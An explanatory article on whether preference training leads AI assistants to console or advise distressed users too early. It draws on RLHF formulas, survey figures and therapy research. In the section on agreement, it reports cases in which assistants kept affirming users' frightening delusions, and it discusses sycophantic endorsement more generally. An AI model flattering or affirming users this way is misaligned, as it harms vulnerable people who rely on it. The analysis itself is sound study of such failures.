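# Do AI assistants hurry distressed people toward feeling better?

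## How assistants learn to comfort people, and what ending distress too early means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to hold a conversation. People use them mainly for information and work, but some also tell them about a death, a panic attack or something they are ashamed of. These are distress conversations, whether or not the person asks for help. One worry is that the assistant consoles or advises too soon, while the person is still working out what to say. Another is that companies unintentionally train assistants to do this, because the people who compare replies during training may favour those that end on a good note. No study so far has tested the whole sequence, from raters' choices to assistants hurrying users.

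Take an invented case. A user writes that their father died three weeks ago and that they feel nothing. An assistant might answer in any of these ways:

- "I'm sorry. Three weeks is very recent. What is the nothing like?"
- "Numbness is often how the mind protects itself. The feelings will come when you're ready for them, and in time the memories will be a comfort."
- "I'm sorry for your loss. Some things that can help: keep to regular meals and sleep, write your father a letter, tell a friend how you are, look for a bereavement group near you."

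All of these replies are kind, and the hopeful reply and the list may be right. But the user hasn't yet said what the trouble is. They might be frightened by the numbness, guilty about it, or relieved because the illness was long. They might not be troubled at all, only puzzled. An assistant that gives the hopeful reply assumes that grief is on its way, which makes relief harder to admit. One that gives the list assumes that the user wants something to do. Asking the question takes one turn and might reveal how the user feels.

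### Premature closure and its four forms

Premature closure means moving a conversation to comfort, a solution or an ending before the person has said what troubles them or is ready to move on. (In medicine, the same term means settling on a diagnosis too soon.) The same words can be premature in the first reply and welcome in the tenth, once the user has explained the problem and is ready to move on. Someone who writes "I've been over all this with my sister, just tell me how to get through the funeral" has asked for practical advice and should probably get it. To judge whether a reply is premature, one needs at least the messages before it, and ideally some idea of what the person would have said next.

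It takes four forms:

- Early reassurance: telling the person that they are all right, or will be, before it is clear what they fear. "What you're feeling is completely normal" is the usual version.
- Early reframing: offering a new interpretation of the situation so that it feels different. Psychologists call this reappraisal. The line about numbness as protection is an example.
- Unrequested advice, like the list of coping steps.
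- A move to end the talk, such as "be gentle with yourself tonight, and I'm here if you need me". The name of a grief counsellor can have the same effect when nothing else comes with it.

A single reply can contain all four, but they are still worth counting separately, because a developer who trained an assistant to stop giving advice might find that it gives more reassurance instead.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, similarly divided supportive replies into separate behaviours. They defined nine with a clinical psychologist, then had two language models score each one in 8,930 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts. Using factor analysis, which looks for behaviours whose scores rise and fall together, they found three groups. Soothing covers validation (telling people their feeling is understandable), calming an acute feeling and affirming the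 person's worth. Reframing covers new interpretations, explanations of why people react as they do, and gentle disagreement with the user's moral view of events. Endorsing covers agreement with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame, and language that heightens the emotion. Soothing and reframing were only moderately correlated, at 0.31, and endorsing was nearly independent of both.

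Early reassurance belongs mostly under soothing, and early reframing under reframing. The scheme has no category for advice or for ending the conversation. It also can't capture timing across a conversation, because Chi and colleagues analysed only the first reply to each post. It does help clear up a common confusion between validating a feeling and closing off discussion of it, since "it makes sense that you feel numb" can lead straight into a question. Endorsement is a separate problem and a form of sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement or flattery. If the bereaved user blamed a brother for the death and the assistant agreed, the conversation might well continue.

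### Four things one could measure

Did the conversation about the father end well? The answer depends on which of four things one looks at.

The easiest thing to measure is the valence of the assistant's reply, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant its language is. Software can compute this from the text, and the hopeful reply would score high and the bare question lower. The next easiest is the user's expressed sentiment, which is the valence of what they type. After the hopeful reply, the user might write "thanks, that helps". But people also say thanks out of politeness, or to get out of a conversation that isn't working, so someone has to ask the user what they feel at that moment. Finding out how the user fares some weeks later, including whether they are sleeping, whether they have talked to anyone, and whether the numbness has lifted, takes a follow-up and a comparison with similar people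 who had a different conversation or none.

These measures can disagree. A user who finally starts to cry would score lower on both expressed sentiment and mood at the end, even though crying could have been the useful part, according to some clinical accounts of staying with a feeling. It's also possible for a user to leave cheerful and be no better off a few days later.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has been fairly careful about what it claims. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) tracked sentiment across conversations but cautioned that the analysis captured expressed language, not emotional states, and that the company had no data on long-term effects. Its later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), is similarly limited because transcripts don't show what people did after the chat.

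### How training shapes the reply

A language model first learns to continue text. Without further training, it might respond to the message about the father by continuing it, as though completing a forum post. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on turning such a model into an assistant, describes a basic recipe of imitation followed by preference training.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, comes first. Developers collect example replies and train the model to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If most examples about grief offer condolences and then a list, the model will learn that pattern before anyone has expressed a preference about it.

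Next the developers collect choices. The model writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks the better one. Raters often use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative and may not be good. His illustration happens to show why this matters for distress. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One sample reply bluntly tells them they'll be fine and says to practise and get some sleep. The other is warm, calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. The warm reply is plainly nicer, but neither asks what the person is panicking about. The user wrote "help", so advice was reasonable, but a rater who thought a question would have been best could only have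 picked the better of these two replies.

The choices then go into a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. Developers usually build it from the imitation-trained model by adding an output layer that returns a single number. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) states the standard assumption linking scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

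P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among raters. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. A high score means that a reply would probably beat others to the same message, but it doesn't guarantee that the reply would help anyone. The score combines warmth, accuracy, length and timing into one number.

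In the last step the assistant writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Left alone, this would push the assistant toward whatever oddities the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. In the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives, the quantity that training tries to raise is

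r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to message x, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant now gives that reply, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave it. The constant β sets how much straying costs. If training has made the hopeful reply ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty on that reply is about 2.3β, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. So the penalty slows the drift toward favoured replies without forbidding it, which is how a slight lean among raters could become a marked habit in the assistant.

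Companies vary this method a lot. Some skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. Many replace human raters with models. Anthropic, for example, had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Newer assistants also get a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reply to someone whose father has died can't be checked against a correct answer, so a person or a model still has to judge it.

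### What the rater sees

Usually the rater sees a message, perhaps with a few turns before it, and two candidate replies. According to Lambert, developers normally collect the rater's choice only on the final turn. Some collect a choice at every turn and continue the conversation from the winning reply, which lets the rater see where that reply leads. Whether the rater should be the person who wrote the message is an open question, partly because people may favor replies that flatter them. A paid rater judging replies about the father is very unlikely to be the person who lost him.

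The rater can therefore judge directly how positive or negative the reply sounds, but has to guess how the user would feel on reading it and what they would type next. Nothing on the screen shows how the user is doing a month later. A thumbs-up button inside the product is better evidence of how the user feels, because the actual user presses it, but people do so right after reading the reply, possibly while they still feel comforted by it.

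### How many people this concerns

Published figures on emotional use run from under 3% to almost half, mostly because they count different things.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) is probably the best starting point for US adults. In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. The question covers any amount of use, and the total includes people who never use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows the share falling with age, from 20% of those under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those 65 and over.

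In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, and 35% said they use AI on at least one day in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. That is far higher than the share who told Pew they do this at all, which is hard to reconcile. Wording explains part of the gap, since Ueda and colleagues told respondents that "concerns" included ordinary personal difficulties. The sample also matters. It came from a commercial panel, the invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point. Ueda and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as national estimates.

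Figures for young people disagree even more. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2%, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally, had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A slightly different question had produced 13.1% a year earlier. Among those who had asked, 43% did so at least monthly and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though McBain and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the chatbots' flattery. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 students surveyed in England used chatbots for mental health support. Age doesn't explain much of the gap, because about 16% of the American respondents under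 18 had said yes (before weighting). A teenager who once asked ChatGPT about exam nerves would count in the American survey but might not think of that as "mental health support" in the English one.

Some studies include only people who use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes one in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so.

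Company logs count conversations rather than people, which makes the share of emotional use look small. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations in 2025 as "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need, including coaching and romantic roleplay. If someone asks Claude for help with code in forty conversations and mentions their father in another, only one of the forty-one counts as affective. In the 2026 study, users sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, but this doesn't show that emotional use doubled, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic defined guidance as asking what one should do in one's own life. That includes questions about careers and money, but probably excludes a message saying only that the user's father had died and that they felt nothing.

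## Three explanations of why an assistant would hurry comfort

If assistants do tend to console or advise people before hearing them out, developers presumably didn't intend it. One possible explanation is that raters prefer replies that bring quick relief, and preference training turns that preference into a habit. Another is that raters mostly reward agreement, though this would make an assistant more likely to stay with a person's account of the trouble than to hurry them past it. It's also possible that neither preference matters much, and that the habit comes from the example replies the assistant imitated, its written instructions, or the way people ordinarily talk to each other.

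More than one of these explanations could be true, but each calls for a different fix. If raters are the cause, for instance, better example replies would help little, because the next round of preference training would undo the improvement.

### Preferences reward quick relief

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in detail in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, though their subject is wider than distress. They argue that preference training works well when a rater can judge success immediately, for example by checking whether code runs. They think it works less well for relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, where the answer someone wants now often isn't the one that will serve them best.

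Anderson and colleagues argue that labels from a single session give too much weight to smooth conversation and "immediate affect repair", which means making the person feel better right away. The labels reflect the immediate benefit of a soothing reply but not any harm that appears after the rating is done.

A developer might try to correct for this by also rewarding good outcomes weeks later, but it is hard to work out which of many actions deserves credit for a result. Machine learning researchers call this problem credit assignment. Say the user whose father died is sleeping better after six weeks. In that time they have read perhaps fifty replies from the assistant, been to the funeral, gone back to work and talked to a sister, so the developer can't easily tell which reply to make more likely. Most users will never report back. Raters' choices are much easier to collect, so developers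 train on those. Tests of finished models also miss later outcomes, since they usually score one reply or one session. Commercial incentives make the problem worse, according to Anderson and colleagues, because companies track satisfaction and retention but rarely learn whether a conversation helped with the user's underlying problem.

One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Single-turn preferences reward a comforting answer such as "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it." Anderson and colleagues, who give this example, don't think the answer is wrong on its own. But hearing it repeatedly over weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, and the answer would not lose points for this on any single-turn test.

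That is close to premature closure. To address it, they suggest scoring each reply on whether it helps the user hold ambiguity "rather than prematurely resolving it", though someone would first have to check that such scores predict outcomes that matter. Another option, which needs more resources, is to train a model to predict from a partial conversation how things will turn out, and to use its predictions as rewards along the way. The option that needs the most is to compare whole conversations by their results, such as whether people later regretted what they did.

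If this explanation is right, raters should prefer the reply that offers relief even when the alternative is equally warm and well written. This preference should be weaker among people who can see how things went afterwards. Assistants should also hurry comfort more as preference training progresses.

Anderson and colleagues anticipate the objection that ordinary preference training gives most people what they want, and that an assistant aiming at their long-term good could feel intrusive or preachy. They reply that they are asking only for an opt-in mode and would leave the default unchanged. That dispute is about what to build. As an explanation of hurrying, the argument has a different weakness, which is that it predicts several other behaviors too. Anderson and colleagues argue that the same short-sighted labels also lead assistants to agree with shaky beliefs and to favor "keeping the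 thread going". An assistant rewarded for keeping people talking wouldn't end the conversation after two messages. So the argument fairly directly predicts early reassurance but gives almost no reason to expect an assistant to end the conversation early. It could predict either more or less early reframing, since a new interpretation relieves some people and annoys others.

### Why a good ending might count for more

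The peak-end rule might explain why raters would favour good endings in particular. According to this rule, which grew out of work by Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman, people judge a past experience largely by how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and much less by how long it lasted or how it felt on average. In a well-known experiment, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another half minute while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, which involved more pain but ended less painfully.

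Under this rule, a user who cried halfway through a conversation but left with a hopeful thought might remember it more fondly than if they had left still just as upset, with the question unresolved. If that makes them more likely to press the thumbs-up button, the company receives feedback that favors hopeful endings.

No one seems to have tested the full rule on ratings of conversations, let alone conversations with distressed people. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) comes closest. It had crowdworkers judge a chatbot turn by turn and then rate the whole conversation. Their judgments of later turns tended to predict the final rating better, which suggests "a possible recency bias", but the analysis didn't test whether the most intense moment carried extra weight. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) similarly found that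 a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. That may have little to do with memory, though, because someone who came for a recommendation leaves with the last one.

*Tartan* (2018) reports a more direct result about endings, from users' ratings of a chatbot. Some conversations ended with a script in which the bot asked whether the user wanted to stop and exchanged pleasantries, while others ended abruptly when Amazon's software detected a wish to stop. Users rated the conversations with a proper goodbye 11% higher. The paper attributes the difference to the goodbye, arguing that the two groups were otherwise indistinguishable. But the developers didn't assign endings at random, and an abrupt cut-off may have lowered one group's ratings more than the pleasantries raised the other's.

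It's also unclear how much of this applies to preference data, since a rater usually compares two replies with both on the screen. The rater has no past experience to remember, and the only "end" is the last line of each reply. The rule fits better when people chat with a model themselves and then give the whole conversation one rating.

### How a slight lean could become a habit

A preference for hope wouldn't have to be strong to matter. Suppose a model can answer the message about the father in only two ways, with the hopeful reply or with the question, and that after imitation training it gives each of them half the time. Suppose raters pick the hopeful reply in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

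r_hope − r_question = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then raises the average score, minus the penalty for straying from the starting point. At the optimum, score minus penalty is equal for both replies. If it were higher for one of them, shifting a little probability toward that reply would still improve the total. Solving for the probabilities gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and π_ref is again the starting probability. With β, the cost of straying, at 0.1, the score gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. A 50:50 split becomes about 88:12. Raters only slightly preferred the hopeful reply, but the assistant now gives it nearly nine times in ten.

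How often the assistant would offer hope depends heavily on β. At β = 1 it would do so 55% of the time, matching the raters. At 0.5 the share would rise to about 60%, and at 0.05 to about 98%.

The calculation also assumes several things that real training satisfies only roughly:

- The reward model learns the gap of 0.20 exactly. With few comparisons, a 55:45 split could easily be noise.
- Training runs all the way to the optimum. Developers may stop well short of it.
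- One score per reply describes the raters. If 55% of them always want hope and 45% always want the question, the formula gives the same 88:12, though nearly half the raters would dislike the result.
- Hope is what the raters are responding to. If the hopeful reply won because it was longer, the model would learn to write at length.

The last assumption matters most because the arithmetic applies to any preference raters have. If they favour agreeing replies 55% of the time, then by the same arithmetic agreement would also take over.

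### Preferences reward agreement

People who worry mainly about sycophancy start with the same raters but expect the assistant to agree with distressed people rather than hurry to comfort them. Someone in distress usually has a story about what went wrong, and going along with it is the safest way to seem kind. Quick comfort is riskier because it often contradicts the person. Someone who has just said their marriage is over may well feel unheard if they are told that things may look different in a month. A rater who imagines being that person could give the hopeful reply a lower score.

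Chi and colleagues compare endorsement, which can sound as warm as validation, with co-rumination, a pattern that the psychologist Amanda Rose studied in children's and teenagers' friendships. Two friends repeatedly go over the same problem, speculating about it and dwelling on how bad it feels. The talk is supportive and can bring them closer, but it also keeps their attention on the distress and may intensify it. Neither friend is hurrying the other toward relief, and both might benefit from changing the subject.

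The most worrying cases that Anderson and colleagues cite are of this kind. They come from press reports of users who developed delusions over days or weeks of conversation. Some of these users told the assistant that they were frightened or unsure what was happening to them. The assistant kept affirming the interpretation that frightened them instead of suggesting a mundane explanation. In one account, the user asked for a sanity check and admitted to mounting stress, and the conversation carried on as before. An assistant with a strong habit of calming people down would presumably have tried to calm these users. However, these are a handful of extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how assistants respond to someone having an ordinary bad week.

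On the agreement view, whether the assistant closes the subject depends on the user. If a bereaved user writes "I'm fine, really, it was expected", the assistant drops the subject, even if the next sentence sounds distressed. If the user wants to go over the last week in the hospital for the fifth time, the assistant does so with them. The view can therefore explain some premature closure, when users play down their own trouble, but it can't easily explain comfort that users resist.

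One way to test this is to see how an assistant responds to a message like "My sister will never speak to me again." It can offer relief only by disagreeing, perhaps by saying that the sister may come round, because agreeing means accepting that the relationship is probably finished. Self-criticism would make a poorer test. If a user writes "I was a terrible son", the reply "you clearly loved him" both offers relief and flatters the user, so a model trained to please might say it for either reason.

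### The habit comes from elsewhere

In both explanations, the habit comes from how raters feel about comfort or agreement. A model could also pick it up from several other sources.

The most obvious explanation is the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning. An employee who writes an example reply to a message about grief has only one turn and wants it to look complete. A question alone looks unfinished, even if it's what a good listener would say. Synthetic counselling data, which a language model writes for training, could have a similar fault. If a developer asks a model for a thousand counselling sessions of ten turns each, most will probably reach some kind of resolution by the tenth turn because a script needs an ending, whereas real sessions often just run out of time.

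Written instructions could also be a cause. If a company tells its assistant to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions depression, the therapist's phone number appears in the first reply because of that rule, whatever raters think of it.

Raters' preference for long answers is hard to classify because it works through preference training but has nothing to do with relief. A reply of 250 words has room for sympathy, an explanation of numbness, five coping steps and a kind farewell, while "What is the nothing like?" has only five words. If raters tend to pick the longer of two replies, they will also tend to pick premature closure. The habit should then disappear when developers compare replies of equal length.

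Finally, models learn from text that people wrote, and people hurry comfort too. Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of everyday talk, have described how people do this. In *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, Jefferson (1988) set out a series of steps that recur when people talk about their troubles. She called the series "vaguely orderly" because some conversations followed it well and others distorted it. Toward the end, speakers tend to make an optimistic remark about how things will turn out, which prepares them to leave the topic.

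Conversations about a death show this clearly. Holt (1993), in *The structure of death announcements*, found that speakers often treat the death as bad news at first, then become steadily more positive until both are mentioning something good, such as that the person died peacefully or worked right up to the end. Then they change the subject or hang up. Drew and Holt (1998), in *Figures of speech*, quote a phone call in which a woman tells her mother that an acquaintance has died at 79. "So he had a good innings didn't he," she says. Her mother agrees, and the woman moves on to the very good evening she had on Saturday.

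A remark that closes a topic needn't be cheerful. Drew and Holt collected about 200 figures of speech, mostly from British and American phone calls. Some of those that closed a topic were optimistic ("it'll iron itself out") and some were resigned ("you can't win"). Both kinds sum up the matter and add no new detail, which signals that the speaker has finished with it. A model that had learned to close topics from human talk should therefore produce resigned closings some of the time, whereas one that had learned to provide relief should hardly ever produce them.

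The other is timing. People mostly make these remarks after the trouble has been discussed, and the other person can refuse them. *Closing Up Closings* (2002) recounts earlier research on phone calls in which one speaker offers a proverb such as "Things always work out for the best" as a possible ending, which the other can accept or decline. Doctors in a hospice also waited for a cue. *Transitioning out of prognostic talk in discussions with families of hospice patients* (Rebecca Anderson, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analysed 20 conversations in which clinicians told families that a patient was about to die. In eleven, the clinician turned to what the staff could do to keep the patient comfortable only after a relative had acknowledged the news. In eight more, relatives raised a question or a worry, and the clinician dealt with that before moving on.

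Among people who are close, a turn to good news may not end the conversation. Beach's *Managing Optimism* studies one family's phone calls from a mother's cancer diagnosis to her death 13 months later. In the first call, the father tells his son how much pain she is in, then adds that "she did have two nice things happen today", one of them a visit from an old friend. They go on talking for more than fifteen minutes. Beach suggests they do so because they share the trouble, whereas the people hearing the news in Holt's recordings were mostly not close to the person who had died.

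Professionals sometimes hurry comfort too. *Oncologist responses to advanced cancer patients' lived illness experiences and effects* describes a patient who, while discussing a new treatment, says he hopes he'll make it. The oncologist replies that all looks good so far and moves on to other upcoming treatments. Optimistic talk was one way oncologists kept patients from saying more about living with the illness. *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life*, a review of recorded consultations, concludes that turning to the positive can sustain hope and is a useful way to finish once people have discussed the prognosis adequately, but can also cut that discussion off.

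Teachers do something similar when pupils expect to fail. Vehkakoski (2020), in *"Can do!" Teacher Promotion of Optimism in Response to Student Failure Expectation*, found 52 such exchanges in 25 Finnish special-education lessons. The teachers reversed the negative statement, mentioned classmates who had managed, praised earlier work or helped with the task. Vehkakoski points out that agreeing with people when they criticize themselves is usually the wrong response, and that disagreeing is a way to show support. So a model could learn from ordinary manners to contradict "I was a terrible son", even if no rater had rewarded it for making people feel better.

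If assistants do learn from talk like this, they may not learn its timing. An example reply to a single message has no later turns, so whoever writes it may fit sympathy, explanation, optimism and goodbye into one paragraph. Optimism that would be reasonable at the end of a conversation would then come too early, in the first reply. This is only a conjecture, and one weakness is that these studies are of speech, mostly on the phone or in clinics, while models learn mainly from written text.

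### Telling the explanations apart

The causes could combine, because the formula for the optimum multiplies the starting probability by the effect of the reward. If the examples had already taught the model to offer hope 90% of the time, the same 55% lean among raters would raise that to about 98.5%, but it would raise a starting rate of 10% to only about 45%. Finding that assistants hurry people therefore wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

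The explanations differ in some of their predictions, and researchers can check some of these differences by measuring preference data or by comparing a model at successive stages of training. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it acts alone. It leaves out the preference for long answers, whose effect should appear during preference training and disappear when the answers being compared are equally long.

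| Situation | Preferences reward quick relief | Preferences reward agreement | The habit comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose between a hopeful reply and an open question, equally long and warm | They favour the hopeful reply | They favour whichever fits the user's own view | They show no steady lean |
| A developer compares the model before and after preference training | Hurrying increases | Agreement increases, and hurrying only where users want to move on | Hurrying is there beforehand and changes little |
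| A user insists that things won't improve | The assistant offers hope anyway | The assistant accepts the bleak view | The assistant offers a stock consolation, sometimes a resigned one |
| A user returns to the trouble after the assistant has comforted them | The assistant tries again to lift their mood | The assistant goes back over the trouble with them | The assistant repeats whatever pattern its examples or instructions contain |

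## Clinical reasons for staying with unresolved feelings

Hurrying distressed people toward relief matters only if they lose something by it. Several schools of therapy hold that they do, though the schools disagree about what is lost. Nearly all their evidence comes from trained clinicians who see the same client for weeks, and some of it applies to a single chat with an assistant much better than the rest.

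### From vague distress to a specific need

Emotion-focused therapists help clients notice what they feel during a session and put it into words. They are wary of early comfort because people who arrive very upset often don't yet know what is upsetting them. *Emotional Processing in Experiential Therapy* (Pascual-Leone and Greenberg, 2007) calls this state global distress, meaning strong emotion with little meaning attached. One client burst into tears ten times a day, but when her therapist asked what was going on, she could say only that she felt "all alone and stuff like that". In the paper, emotional processing means moving from this state to feelings specific enough to act on.

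One model of how therapy clients work through distress is based on videos of six sessions. Global distress usually gives way to fear, shame, or anger aimed only at pushing someone away. The client may then voice a harsh judgement of themselves and a need, such as to be loved or to be safe. The need is the turning point, because people who feel that they deserved love can be angry on their own behalf, comfort themselves, or grieve for what they never had. One man was so ashamed that he monitored everything he said. Two sessions later he called his father disgusting, and then told him, in an imagined conversation, "I should have had a father who loved me."

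Pascual-Leone and Greenberg then tested the model on 34 clients, most of them with depression or anxiety, using one episode of global distress from each. Raters coded the feelings as they appeared. Other raters scored how deeply the client explored their inner experience in the last 15% of the episode, and an outside clinician checked the result. Half the episodes were judged productive and half unproductive.

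| What the client expressed | Productive episodes (of 17) | Unproductive episodes (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear or shame | 13 | 12 |
| A harsh judgement of themselves | 10 | 9 |
| A need | 14 | 6 |
| Hurt or grief | 14 | 3 |
| Self-soothing | 12 | 2 |
| Anger on their own behalf | 9 | 0 |

Clients in both groups felt ashamed and condemned themselves about equally often, but the groups differed in what came next. The feelings also tended to occur in the predicted order. The full four-step sequence appeared in 9 of 18 cases, a result that occurred by chance in fewer than 1 in 250 simulations.

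This is decent evidence that the later feelings go with productive sessions, but weaker evidence that staying with distress produces them. Productive episodes lasted 32 minutes on average, against 21.5 for the others, so those clients had more time to reach the later steps. The measure of success also overlaps with what it is supposed to confirm, since someone who names a need and grieves over it is almost by definition exploring their inner experience. Pascual-Leone and Greenberg also deliberately left out the clients' own ratings of their mood, because good work within a session doesn't necessarily improve mood straight afterwards.

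In the model, comfort comes late, and it comes from the client. The woman who had been crying ten times a day later told herself "You deserve to be treated well" and thought of the husband and sister who loved her. An assistant could easily write much the same thing in its first reply, but under this model it would help her less then, because she would not yet have felt the need it meets.

*Undoing Self‐Contempt in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Kramer, Grandjean and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the later feelings don't depend on emotion-focused therapy in particular. Kramer and colleagues filmed patients, outside their therapy, in a staged dialogue with their own self-critical voice at the start of treatment and again two months later. Of the 50 patients, 27 had a brief treatment that linked their emotions to events in their relationships, and 23 had usual care, in which therapists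 were not to focus explicitly on emotion. The share who expressed self-compassion and assertive anger rose only in the first group. The original trial assigned treatments at random, but this analysis left out 26 patients who had completed only one dialogue, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable. The paper also cites three meta-analyses that connect emotional processing during sessions with better results across several kinds of therapy.

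An assistant could probably manage the first step of the sequence, finding out what the distress is about. But the remaining steps took about half an hour with a clinician who could see the client's face and hear their voice. The research also concerns people in global distress. The user who feels nothing about their father's death lacks the strong emotion that global distress involves, so it's unclear whether the model applies to them.

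### What one grieving client accepted and refused

Averages like these don't show which remarks help someone go on. *Managing Distress Over Time in Psychotherapy* (Muntigl, 2020) follows one client through half an hour of therapy, turn by turn. The client, whom Muntigl calls Eve, was in her fifteenth session of treatment for depression. Her brother had died about four years earlier, and she had just watched a recording of the previous session, in which she had begun to talk about his death.

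An open question, like comfort, can come too soon. The therapist began by asking Eve what was happening inside her right now, the sort of question that critics of hurried comfort tend to recommend. Eve answered that she was tired and didn't have good resources at the moment, and she kept avoiding the subject.

The therapist did better when she stayed close to Eve's own words. Eve said she'd had no idea how deeply the death had affected her, and that she had been cruising on, then scrambling, then treading water. She nodded as the therapist summed this up and suggested that there might be a hole in the ship. But then the therapist began to draw conclusions. She said that the death had been significant and that perhaps Eve had never taken the time to process it and change course, and she asked whether that sounded important to do. Eve mocked her ("gee when you put it like that") and complained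 that all this was obvious. She thought the interpretation was true but no use to her. She also rejected a later suggestion that she might be angry about having had to watch the recording.

About fifteen minutes in, after Eve had ridiculed another such remark, the therapist agreed that it sounded too rational. Eve said that the whole thing was too emotional even to talk about. The therapist leaned toward her, waited six and a half seconds, and said that words didn't seem able to express what Eve was feeling right now. Eve cried for several minutes, then sobbed through most of the next ten minutes while the therapist told her that there would be time for words later.

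Muntigl regards this as productive, and most therapists of this school would agree. But he studied only one session and didn't measure whether Eve was better a month later. Her weeping also followed fourteen earlier sessions, and he argues that it depended on her feeling safe with her therapist.

An assistant can easily copy the part about wording by repeating "treading water" back to the person and holding off on saying what it means. It can't lean in. It also can't really keep silent, because a chat assistant normally answers every message and then does nothing until the next one arrives. The closest it can come to silence is a very short reply, much like the "mm hm" counsellors use to show they are listening. Eve's case also suggests that an assistant's interpretation could be entirely correct and still make a grieving person feel that the assistant had missed the point.

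### Why people argue with help

Eve's irritation would not surprise practitioners of motivational interviewing, a counselling style first used with problem drinkers. Its developers, William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, coined the term "righting reflex" for the helper's automatic urge to find what is wrong and fix it. In *The Righting Reflex*, a short Psychwire talk, Rollnick presents this urge as a hazard of the good intentions that draw people into helping professions. He says clients "tend to shut down" when the helper takes over the problem.

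The proposed mechanism depends on ambivalence. A drinker usually has reasons to stop and reasons to carry on. If the counsellor argues for stopping, the drinker is left to argue for carrying on, and people are partly persuaded by what they hear themselves say. On this view, resistance is a reaction to how the counsellor is behaving at that moment. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors, takes the same view and advises them to listen more carefully or change direction when a client resists.

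The best evidence that persuasion can increase resistance comes from an experiment described in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009). Researchers randomly assigned drinkers to one of two styles of feedback, both delivered by the same counsellors. In one, the counsellors tried to persuade clients and confronted any resistance. In the other, they listened, reflected back what they heard, and drew out the clients' own worries. Clients in the persuasion group resisted about twice as much as those in the listening group and spoke in favour of change about half as much. In a separate study, resistance rose when clinicians directed and fell when they listened, even within a single session.

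There is weaker evidence for the second half, that this affects what people do later. The more clients resisted, the more they were drinking 6, 12 and 24 months afterwards. But those who argued hardest may already have been the least ready to stop, and how much clients talked in favour of change did not predict outcomes. Trials of the whole method are also mixed. Miller and Rose list many successes, but also null results for smoking, eating disorders and drug dependence, and some large trials in which the method worked at certain clinics and failed at others.

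The mechanism needs only words, so it could plausibly operate in a chat. Suppose a user writes that they ought to ring their estranged sister but can't face it. An assistant that replies with five reasons to ring invites the user to explain why it's hopeless. The research is less relevant to someone whose father has died, because a death isn't a decision and may involve no ambivalence to provoke. It also doesn't support answering everything with a question. SAMHSA warns counsellors about the question-and-answer trap and suggests following each open question with at least two statements that reflect what the person has said.

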